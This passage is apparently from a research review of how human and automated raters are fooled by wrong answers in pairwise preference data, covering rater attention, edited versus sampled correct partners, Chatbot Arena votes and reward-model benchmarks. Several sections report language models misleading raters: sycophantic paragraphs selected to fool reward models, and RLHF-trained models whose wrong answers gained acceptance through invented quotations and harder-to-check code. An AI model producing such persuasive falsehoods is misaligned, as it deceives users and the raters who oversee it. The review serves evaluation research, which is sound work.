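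Automated raters sometimes do worse when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested language models both ways in *The Comparative Trap*. One test set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which one answer looks good but does not follow the instruction. The other, MT-Bench, has 1,131 human judgments of ordinary model answers. The table gives the share of pairs on which the automated rater agreed with the human label.

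| Automated rater | LLMBar-Adversarial, scored separately | LLMBar-Adversarial, compared | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparing two answers helped the automated raters on ordinary answers and hurt them on misleading ones. The team read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices, and in 64 of them the rater had correctly described the bad answer's weakness before picking it. Having the models reason about each answer alone before comparing them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54%.

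Jeong and colleagues suggest that direct comparison draws attention to superficial qualities. In the simple choice model, this would raise g, the weight on style. Edited pairs barely differ in style, so the problem should mostly affect sampled pairs, but the team did not test edited pairs. They cite studies from the 1970s in which people simplified hard choices by ignoring information, but they used no human raters themselves, and the harm from comparing fell from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o.

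### When raters miss the difference

All of this assumes that raters see the difference. If they skim two nearly identical texts, they may miss a changed word and call a tie, or pick at random if the study does not allow ties. Likeness would then make the correct answer harder to pick.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a model in which the log-odds of a choice are

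η + β × (difference in value)

The difference in value between two answers is the difference the rater would find after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how much of the rater's attention reaches that difference, and η covers habits such as favoring the first answer. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both kinds can produce a 50-50 vote, and Xing proves that votes alone are not enough, in general, to separate value, attention and habit.

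There is some evidence that raters skim. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to compare answers from a public preference dataset, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. They blurred the text except where the reader pointed the mouse, to record what people read. Raters spent a meaningful amount of time on 55% of the words in the answers. The 55% figure overstates how much they skimmed, since readers normally pass over words like "the." But the skipped words clustered near the ends of the answers, and raters re-read no more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. Experimenters have also swapped a rater's chosen answer for the rejected one without the rater noticing.

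Raters should therefore be more likely to notice an error near the start of an answer. The composer's name is in the first sentence of the anthem answer, where most raters would read it. A false date for the act of Congress, in the last sentence, would be easier to miss. De Langis and colleagues used ordinary answers rather than edited pairs, and reading with a mouse is slower than normal reading, so their results support this only indirectly.

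### Telling the two predictions apart

The fooling rate alone may not show whether likeness affects choice, because the two effects can cancel. Suppose half the raters miss the altered word and choose at random, while the other half choose the wrong answer 27% of the time. The fooling rate is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 27%, or about 38%. This is about the same as the rate for the sampled pair at distance 2, so a study comparing the two designs would find no difference and might conclude that likeness has no effect.

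Highlighting the changed words would help test whether raters skim past them. Researchers could show one group of raters plain edited pairs, a second group the same pairs with the changed words highlighted, and a third group sampled pairs matched for style. If likeness makes comparison easier and raters read carefully, the first two groups should have about the same fooling rate, and it should be lower than the third group's. If raters skim, highlighting should lower the fooling rate and the number of ties. Highlighting may also prompt raters to check a fact they would otherwise have let pass, which could explain part of any improvement.

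Response times could supplement this test. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The size of the difference could be inferred slightly from the time a single choice took, but hardly at all from the choice itself. Similarly, a rater who notices two rival names and cannot decide should take longer than one who notices no difference. Judging angles is much simpler than judging text, so researchers would have to check whether this holds for answers.

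### Votes between related models

The largest body of human evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were and tested whether votes between closely related models were more lopsided than the models' overall scores implied.

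Excluding ties, votes between related models were more lopsided than their Bradley-Terry scores predicted. The log-odds were 1.37 times the predicted value for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one model generation, and 1.12 times for other models from one company, all relative to pairs of unrelated models. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. In the moderate utility model, where a smaller distance between options makes choices more lopsided, two versions of a model are at 1/1.37, or 0.73, times the distance between unrelated models. If the scores imply that 27% of voters prefer the weaker model, a multiplier of 1.37 lowers that to 20%.

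A smaller set of 135,634 votes on newer models gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. In that set, similar wording predicted lopsided votes better than similar meaning did. This is encouraging for edited pairs, where the wording is almost the same.

Voters also called a tie more often between related models (44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes) than between unrelated ones (35%). Evenly matched models tie more often whether or not they are related. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across heavily compared Chatbot Arena pairs and 21.1% among the closest of them. But when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar score gaps, related models still tied more often in most comparisons. Some voters may have missed the differences between near-copies while others saw them clearly, so both predictions may be partly right. The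 effect for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win for both models.

Xing also analyzed Chatbot Arena votes and found that no single score per model could reproduce them. Differences in attention between pairs could explain this, but so could likeness between the answers. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make votes between near-copies less decisive, but they found that these votes were more decisive.

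These votes come from human raters, but they are only indirect evidence about edited pairs. Nobody labeled the answers as correct or wrong, and answers from two versions of a model are far less alike than an answer and its one-word correction. Voters' tastes may also explain part of the effect. If people disagree about a chatty tone, that disagreement stops affecting their votes when both versions are chatty, and the same would happen in an edited pair.

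In a further experiment, four automated raters judged answers from eight models to 200 prompts. On pairs of model versions, all four were more decisive than expected from a single score per model, by estimated factors of 1.15 to 1.49, though one of the four results could be chance. Results for pairs of models of different sizes were mixed. Some choices also included a third answer. When it came from a close relative of one of the first two models, it took votes mostly from that model's answer. This effect was weaker in comparisons within a single prompt, and clear for only two of the four raters.

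The best available test for same-model pairs uses 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, from an OpenAI project published in 2020. Votes between two summaries by the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the summaries' estimated quality implied, with comparisons between human and model summaries as the baseline. But the multiplier was only 1.02 in the part of the data used to train reward models. Across pairs of model summaries, votes became less decisive as the summaries became more similar in meaning, the opposite of the pattern on Chatbot Arena. Bakshi and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

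## Experiments with human raters

Several teams have run experiments with answers they knew to be right or wrong, unlike the researchers who analyzed Chatbot Arena votes. None aimed to study how to build a correct partner, but two compared the same wrong answers with more than one kind of correct answer, and the kind they used made a large difference to the results.

### A long correct answer or a short one

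Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much facts, length and language matter to people who compare model answers. They took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each. Six versions were about 100 words long. One was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. The other two had no factual errors but had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English or the grammar mistakes of an intermediate one. The remaining six versions followed the same plan at about 50 words. GPT-4 sometimes left out the mistakes it was told to include, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited it where necessary.

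GPT-4 wrote each version separately, and Wu and Aji then edited each by hand to fit its description, not to match the other versions. The correct answers are therefore not edited partners of the wrong ones. The three answers about stress, for example, share few phrases. The correct answer recommends exercise, a healthy diet, sleep, relaxation and the support of friends or professionals. The version with minor errors recommends running a marathon, sleeping ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. The version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga," a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

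Raters saw a question with two versions side by side and picked the better one or called a tie. The team paired every version with every other in both orders, and 377 crowd workers judged the resulting 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of these comparisons.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The expected score of answer A against answer B is

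1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R is the rating and a tie counts as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, on which 174 points equal one unit of log-odds. The table gives some of the ratings and the score they imply for the correct 100-word answer against each other version.

| Version | Crowd rating | Correct answer's expected score, crowd | Expert rating | Correct answer's expected score, experts |
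|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | | 1162 | |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |
| Intermediate learner's grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 61% | 1108 | 58% |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 67% | 1029 | 68% |

Crowd workers penalized an answer more for being short than for containing several major errors. In the simple choice model, halving an answer's length lowered its log-odds of being chosen by 0.70 with the crowd and 0.77 with the experts. Major errors lowered them by 0.38 with the crowd and 1.55 with the experts. The two groups therefore gave length similar weight, but the experts gave correctness about four times as much weight as the crowd did.

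The ratings also show how much the fooling rate depends on the partner. The next table gives the expected score of each 100-word wrong answer against the long and the short correct answer. This score is the fooling rate with ties counted as half.

| Wrong answer | Crowd, long partner | Crowd, short partner | Experts, long partner | Experts, short partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 48% | 65% | 46% | 65% |
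| Several minor errors | 42% | 59% | 31% | 49% |
| Several major errors | 41% | 58% | 17% | 31% |

A researcher who used only the short partner would have reported that most crowd workers prefer answers with major errors to correct ones. With the long partner, the same raters favored the correct answer by a small margin.

These percentages are estimates that assume one score per version explains all the votes, which may not hold when answers are similar. Human raters also called many ties, which pulls the ratings together. Every version starts with a rating of 1000, which moves by at most 32 points per comparison, and each appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. The expert ratings therefore had little time to settle, and the true gaps may be larger.

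The long correct answer matches the wrong ones in length but not in content, so it is a worse partner than an edited answer would be. Edited partners would be most useful for explaining the crowd's 41%. If the rate fell sharply once the two texts differed only in the coffee and the Floga, other differences in wording must have distracted the workers before. If it stayed near 41%, the workers were probably not checking the advice at all. Edited partners are less promising for single minor errors. Few raters could find out whether John Zen exists, so a pair that differed only in his name would probably produce ties or an even split.

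### A bare correction or an explained one

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people and reward models prefer an answer that confirms a user's mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that eating carrots improves night vision. In each test, a user states one of these misconceptions and asks for a comment.

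The wrong answer was a paragraph arguing for the misconception. To produce it, the team instructed a model to deceive the reader subtly, sampled 4,096 paragraphs, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The correct partner was either a bare correction written by a person, such as "I don't think that's right," or a model-written paragraph explaining why the user was wrong.

The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, preferred the deceptive paragraph to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred the explained correction to the deceptive paragraph. Even in the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, it preferred the deceptive paragraph to the explained correction only 45% of the time.

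Human raters compared wrong answers only with explained corrections, not with bare ones. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgments. The instructions asked which answer was better and told raters not to look anything up. Raters usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They might have chosen the wrong answer much more often over a bare correction, as the reward model did, because "I don't think that's right" gives someone with no opinion about carrots no reason to reject a confident paragraph.

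The team kept the best of 4,096 deceptive paragraphs but did not select the explained corrections in the same way. They wanted to learn how raters would cope with a very persuasive model, so this imbalance makes sense. But the fooling rates would overestimate errors in a company's ordinary preference data, because its raters seldom see wrong answers selected this way.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Sharma and his colleagues measured a misconception's difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that it was true, so the hardest group is also the most likely to contain statements that are partly right. One such statement is that "the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing," which is partly a matter of opinion. The team acknowledges that some of the 266 statements may be factual.

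Editing the deceptive paragraph into a correct partner is hardly possible here, because every sentence supports the falsehood and a correction has to replace nearly all of them. The nearest equivalent is a paragraph of similar length, by the same model, that supports the truth. The explained correction comes close to that.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, where both answers came from models and nobody had matched them. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs, and then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But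 GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so where it made the same mistake as the raters, the analysis would count a wrong answer as the truthful one.

### A human partner for a model's answer

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), the partner for a wrong ChatGPT answer was written by a person rather than by the same model. The team put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT and labeled its answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, and 77% were wordier than the human ones.

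Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human answers the site had marked as accepted. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. They overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. The programmers said they had preferred wrong answers because those answers were comprehensive and well written.

The 35% includes pairs in which ChatGPT's answer was right, so it does not measure how often programmers were fooled. It also combines at least two causes, since a programmer may have missed an error or liked ChatGPT's thoroughness enough to forgive it. An edited partner, made by correcting ChatGPT's wrong answer and leaving the rest of the text alone, would have separated these causes. Both answers would have been equally thorough, so most of the remaining votes for the wrong one would have come from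 programmers who did not see the error or did not know the right answer.

But Kabir's team wanted to know whether ChatGPT would mislead programmers who used it in place of Stack Overflow, and the human answer is the right partner for that question. The result does not carry over to other human partners. In the first RewardBench, for example, reward models nearly always picked the shorter human partner. With only 12 participants, one or two people with strong preferences could also have moved the 35% noticeably.

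### Tone and the judgment of facts

The simple choice model has separate terms for correctness and style, but Wu and Aji's second round of voting suggests that raters do not separate the two. This time, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowd workers rated the correct 100-word answers at 1056 and the correct 50-word answers at 963, which means they would call the longer answer more accurate about 63% of the time. They rated short answers with several major errors at 955, almost the same as the short correct answers.

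In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the tone by adding a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the 1,500 texts, another scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. Workers saw two texts at a time but scored each separately. The researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

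Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found. The shortfall was largest for assertive texts and smallest for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought the cautious texts contained more. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, though this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

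Raters may therefore like a sampled partner less for its cautious tone, and they may also suspect it of errors it does not contain. Suppose a model answers the anthem question once with "It was Francis Scott Key" and once with "I believe it may have been John Stafford Smith." A rater who picks Key may be reacting only to the hedge. An edited partner avoids this problem because it keeps the tone of the wrong answer, as long as the editor does not add a hedge while correcting it.

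Editing does not entirely remove the effect of tone. If raters examine confident claims less closely, they will miss more errors in confident wrong answers even when the partner sounds just as confident. Researchers who use only confident wrong answers will then probably get a higher fooling rate from edited pairs than those who use cautious ones. Hosking and his coauthors did not test pairs that matched in tone.

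In an earlier experiment with 900 texts, the same team measured how much each type of error lowered quality scores. Refusals to answer lowered them the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The team also included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts without regard to the prompt. A poor impression of one quality seems to lower ratings of the others, so if a sampled partner drifts off topic, raters may conclude that its facts are wrong too.

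Disagreement with the user is harder to separate from correctness than tone is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, two sycophantic versions were told to support the user to a lesser or greater degree, and a fourth had no personality instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without personality instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

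The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the one without instructions.

This experiment gives no fooling rate, because the participants discussed matters of opinion or their own writing and never chose between a wrong and a correct answer. But it suggests a limit of editing. If a wrong answer agrees with the user, its correct partner has to disagree, so no editor can correct the error and hold agreement constant. Sharma's team avoided part of this problem by using raters who were not the user and may not have held the mistaken belief. Their result is therefore a better measure of whether people can recognize the truth, but a worse guide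 to preference data in which users rate answers to their own questions.

### One answer per question

Some researchers prepare closely matched answers but never show them together. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and checked the answers by hand. They then gave each model the true answer and had it write a false one to the same question. This is close to a corrupting edit, although the model could also change other parts of the answer. The team kept a question only if two other language models both judged that the false answer did not imply the true one.

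Each of 599 people in the United States rated 18 answers, and nobody saw two answers to the same question. On a five-point scale, they rated true answers 0.82 points more accurate than false ones and 0.75 points more satisfying. The gap in perceived accuracy was 0.93 points for people who tolerate uncertainty well and 0.72 points for people who strongly want definite answers. In the simple choice model, these two kinds of people would have different values of b, so the log-odds in the three-way design would not add up if their votes were pooled.

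Participants also thought the AI was more confident in its true answers. The rewriting may have changed the tone along with the facts, or people who doubted an answer may have read less confidence into it. The team could check this by having the models rewrite the false answers back into true ones, as in Reber and colleagues' method, and comparing the confidence ratings again.

The ratings do not translate into a fooling rate, which also depends on how widely the ratings of each answer vary. Showing raters the same material side by side would measure the fooling rate directly, and the rate might be lower because raters could compare the conflicting claims.

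Some participants also saw refusals, in which the AI said it was unable to answer. They were less satisfied with these than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction with a refusal that gave no reason averaged about 1.2 out of 5. A sampled partner may also be a refusal if the model lacks the answer, so researchers have to decide whether a refusal counts as a correct partner. If it does, many raters will probably prefer the wrong answer, and the fooling rate will partly measure their dislike of refusals.

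An earlier experiment from the same group, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), used true content and versions with minor or major false statements. People found the content less truthful the worse the errors were. The experts in Wu and Aji's study ranked the answers in the same order. A warning that the content might be inaccurate helped people detect the false statements and did not significantly lower their trust in the true ones.

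*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check what a chatbot tells them, combines sampling with editing. The researchers sampled a correct and an incorrect answer to each question from one chatbot that could search the web. They then removed a few words or links so that the two answers had a similar structure. Participants who got the incorrect answer to a question all saw the same one, which the researchers chose because it was the most common misleading answer in the search results.

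Sampling a correct answer separately and trimming it to match the wrong one takes less work than editing the wrong answer into a correct one, and it works for errors that run through a whole argument. The two answers end up with the same shape but different wording. Trimming can also remove a real clue. If a model's correct answers tend to include more links than its wrong ones, and researchers cut the extra links, their raters lose information that the people who label preference data would have.

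### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen's team compared a model's wrong answers from before and after RLHF, using only questions it got wrong both times. Each reading question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. On these questions, the model therefore gave the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed. Raters saw the passage and both possible answers, but no argument for the correct one.

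The rise in acceptance was therefore largely due to the arguments. It was about 24 points whether the reward model was built for the task or general. According to Wen and colleagues, the arguments after training were less often self-contradictory, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. In one example, a made-up quotation with precise figures on research spending persuaded a rater that the wrong answer was right.

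Acceptance of the programs rose by 18.3 points, but the match is looser because two wrong programs can fail in different ways. The computer science students who judged the programs could run them on their own inputs. After training, the wrong programs had fewer separate functions and were harder to read, and they often passed every test a student tried. One passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

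Raters accepted more wrong answers and also made more mistakes overall. On reading answers, the share of mistaken judgments rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the specialized reward model, which is worse than chance, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the general one. On programs it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A greater readiness to accept any answer would not by itself explain the rise on reading answers. About half of those answers were correct, so fewer mistakes on correct answers would have roughly canceled the extra mistakes on wrong ones.

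A correct partner would have settled this more directly, since a rater who must choose one of two answers cannot accept both. It would also have made some errors easier to find. A student with a wrong program and a correct one could run both on the same inputs and compare the results. With an edited partner, the student would only need to examine the few changed lines.

A single set of pairs, on the other hand, cannot show that training made wrong answers more convincing. For that, researchers need wrong answers from before and after training. One way to combine the two designs is to show the same correct answer beside each of them. Let c be the correct answer, w0 the wrong answer from before training and w1 the wrong answer from after it. In the Bradley-Terry model,

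log-odds(c over w0) − log-odds(c over w1) = score(w1) − score(w0)

so the score of the correct answer drops out and the effect of training on the wrong answer remains. With the specialized reward model, acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, or by 0.99 in log-odds. If raters' choices between two answers moved by the same amount, a correct answer that beat the old wrong answer 73% of the time would beat the new one only about half the time. This is a rough conversion, because accepting an answer and preferring it to another are different judgments.

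Edited partners would hide much of this effect. An editor correcting a wrong answer written after training would keep its confident, consistent style, so training would improve both answers in the pair. The fooling rate would then measure whether the error had become harder to notice, but not how much the surrounding text had improved. Many of the reading answers also could not be edited this way, because their arguments lead step by step to the wrong choice.

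Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, question whether ordinary RLHF would have produced the same result. They examined the code and found that the training process cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models did not see the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but not to be correct. For the programming task, the process also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

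They then repeated one of the three training runs with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the earlier pattern of reward rising without accuracy disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, so the missing text alone did not cause it. The reward model's design was based on an earlier study, and Wen told them that the human judges in that study had not had access to the whole story either.

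Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters. Their criticism concerns how often normal training produces misleading answers. It does not overturn the finding that raters accepted the later wrong answers more often than the earlier ones, which is the relevant finding for designing rater studies.

### The missing comparison

None of these teams made a correct partner by repairing a model's own wrong answer, and none showed raters an edited and a sampled partner for the same wrong answer. No published study appears to have done so as of December 2026. The closest substitutes are Wu and Aji's long and short correct answers and the bare and explained corrections from Sharma's team, though only the reward model judged both kinds of correction.

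The material for a direct test already exists. Kabir's team has about 270 ChatGPT answers with natural errors, and an editor could use the team's sentence-by-sentence labels to find what to repair. Each question also has a separate human answer, and researchers could sample more answers from a model and keep the correct ones. If each wrong answer had an edited and a sampled partner, and five raters judged each of the three comparisons per question, the study would need about 4,000 judgments, fewer than Wu and Aji collected. The main difficulty would be finding raters, since they would have to be programmers.

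## Benchmarks that vary who wrote the two answers

A pair that misleads an automated rater or reward model may not mislead a human rater. But these models are cheaper to use than people, so researchers have tested them on more kinds of pair. Several benchmarks take their questions from the same collections but differ in who wrote the two answers, so comparing their scores shows how much the choice of correct partner matters. The score is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the correct answer, so a score of 70% means a fooling rate of 30%.

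### A person's solution against a model's

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled *RewardBench* from many smaller sets of pairs. Most of its ordinary chat pairs match an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Alpaca 7B. FsfairX, a public reward model, chose correctly on 99.4% of them. It chose correctly on 65.1% of a harder set, which includes pairs of similar style where one answer addresses a slightly different request.

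The math part pairs a person's correct solution with a wrong one by GPT-4 for each of 447 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. RewardMath, the later test, uses the same collection and has one GPT-4 rewrite and nine wrong solutions per problem. The wrong solutions come from 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). *AceMath* lists scores on both tests. The last column is a conversion explained below.

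| Rater | RewardBench math, two solutions | RewardMath, ten solutions | RewardMath score converted to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 26.0% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 20.5% | 70% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 96.9% | 22.2% | 72% |
| InternLM2 20B | 95.1% | 34.0% | 82% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 37.3% | 84% |
| Skywork-o1 PRM 7B | 78.5% | 51.3% | 90% |
| AceMath 72B | 97.1% | 68.9% | 95% |

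GPT-4o works as an automated rater here, and the others are reward models. Skywork-o1 PRM, which grades a solution step by step, did worse than the others on human solutions, perhaps because people leave out steps that models write down.

### Two candidates or ten

Much of the fall in the table comes from the larger number of candidates. In the Bradley-Terry formula extended to ten options, if the odds of choosing the correct solution over any one wrong solution are w, the chance of choosing it over nine equally attractive wrong ones is w / (w + 9). A score of a on ten candidates therefore corresponds to pairwise odds of 9a / (1 − a). ArmoRM's score of 20.5% corresponds to odds of 2.3, or 70% accuracy on pairs. Its score fell 78 points in total, about 29 from the change of solutions and about 49 from the extra candidates.

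Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) directly tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* For each of 483 RewardMath problems, they paired the correct solution with one of the nine wrong ones, chosen at random. GPT-4o, asked simply to pick the better solution, was right 75.4% of the time, close to the 76% in the table. The match may be partly luck, since a longer prompt that told GPT-4o to solve the problem first raised its accuracy to 87.9%.

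The same team reports that a simple GPT-4o rater scored above 90% on RewardBench's math pairs. That implies a drop of about 15 points or more once the number of candidates is equal, whereas the 72.5% in the table implies no drop. The team's figures give the better comparison because it used similar methods on both sets.

Findeis and colleagues did not test reward models on these pairs, but extra candidates cannot fully explain why reward models fail more often on RewardMath than on RewardBench. ArmoRM failed on 79.5% of the RewardMath problems. Each failure requires at least one of the nine wrong solutions to outscore the correct one, so an average wrong solution must do so at least 79.5/9, or 8.8%, of the time, compared with 1.3% on RewardBench. For InternLM2 7B, the same calculation gives at least 7.0%, compared with 5.1% on RewardBench, so the change of solutions may have mattered much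 less for that model.

This remaining effect is not purely one of style, because RewardMath changed who wrote the wrong solutions as well as who wrote the correct one. *JudgeBench* also suggests that RewardBench's reasoning scores may be inflated, because developers often train reward models on the dataset that supplied its math pairs. A cleaner experiment would keep GPT-4's wrong solutions and change only the correct ones.

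### When raters prefer the model's answer

A human-written partner does not always make the choice easier. Findeis and colleagues took 310 hard programming problems from the APPS dataset, used its existing solutions as the correct answers, and had GPT-4 write programs until every problem had a failing one. Automated raters chose the correct program only 26 to 42% of the time, depending on the rater and prompt. GPT-4o with the longer prompt scored 38%, and 72% when it could run the code.

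The reward models in the table favored human solutions, while these raters favored GPT-4's. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models favor text resembling their own. If so, the style term g × Δ in the simple choice model would be positive in one test and negative in the other, although a person wrote the correct partner in both. The problems were much harder to judge than most of RewardBench's, so style may not fully explain the difference.

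### A planted bug or a second attempt

Unlike its math pairs, RewardBench's code pairs each match a correct program with a buggy version of it, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens. There are 164 tasks in each of six programming languages. The simple GPT-4o rater scored above 97% in every language. Lambert and colleagues weight math and code equally in their reasoning score. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on reasoning overall and 98.7% on math, which implies about 96% on code.

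Liu and colleagues took the tasks for RM-Bench's code section from the same collection, but sampled both programs from GPT-4o. They got a usable pair for 228 of the 984 tasks. The 20 best reward models scored between 49.6% and 59.4%, where guessing gives 50%. FsfairX scored 86.4% on RewardBench's math and code together, but 63.2% on RM-Bench's math and 54.8% on its code.

The near-identical programs may have been easier to compare, as research on similarity predicts. But the pairs also differ in where the errors came from. A planted bug may be cruder than one GPT-4o wrote while trying to solve the task, and the 228 remaining tasks are ones GPT-4o sometimes failed. RM-Bench's averages also include pairs in which the wrong answer has richer formatting. Researchers could separate these causes by fixing GPT-4o's wrong programs with as few changes as possible and testing the fixed programs as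 the correct partners on the same 228 tasks.

### Two answers from one model

Besides differences in style, *JudgeBench* gives two reasons for not pairing answers from different models. A weak model's mistakes may be too obvious, and automated raters tend to favor answers by their own model. Both answers in every pair come from GPT-4o, and the questions come from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

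Automatic checkers sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of its format, which would have let raters spot the "wrong" answer without judging its content. The team therefore had a second model check each answer and dropped any answer for which the two checks gave different results. The final set has 154 knowledge pairs, 98 reasoning pairs, 56 math pairs and 42 coding pairs.

JudgeBench showed automated raters each pair in both orders and gave credit only if their combined verdict favored the correct answer. A rater that guesses separately each time would score about 25%, while one that guesses once and sticks to its choice would score 50%. JudgeBench scores are therefore not directly comparable with scores from tests that show each pair once.

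| Automated rater | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. These scores show how hard the pairs were for models of about the same ability as the one that wrote them. They don't indicate what automated raters can do in late 2026, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini date from early 2025 and models have improved greatly since.

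Scores also depend on which model wrote the pair. The team built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A model that makes a mistake when answering may judge the same mistake correct when rating. Which model wrote the answers probably matters less for human raters, but this result is a reason not to replace them with the model that wrote the answers.

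The team also had four models answer the questions themselves, and each model's overall accuracy was usually close to its accuracy as a rater. GPT-4o, for example, answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Coding was an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Seeing a correct program beside a wrong one apparently did not make up for the difficulty of checking two unfamiliar programs.

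Findeis and colleagues compared human and automated raters on pairs of answers to 100 factual questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each question twice, then the team planted one to three errors in one answer and corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other. Three human raters called ties on 18% of pairs and picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time when they did not call a tie. GPT-4o scored 63% with a simple prompt and 78% with a longer one. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o from below the human score to just above it, so an automated rater's score is a poor estimate of the human fooling rate unless someone has checked it against people.

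### Nine pairings from one pair

A pair with matching style can't show how large a style difference it would take to change raters' choice. To measure this, Liu and colleagues produced each correct and each wrong answer in three styles. GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. The team had it remove the formatting without changing the content, then summarize the plain version.

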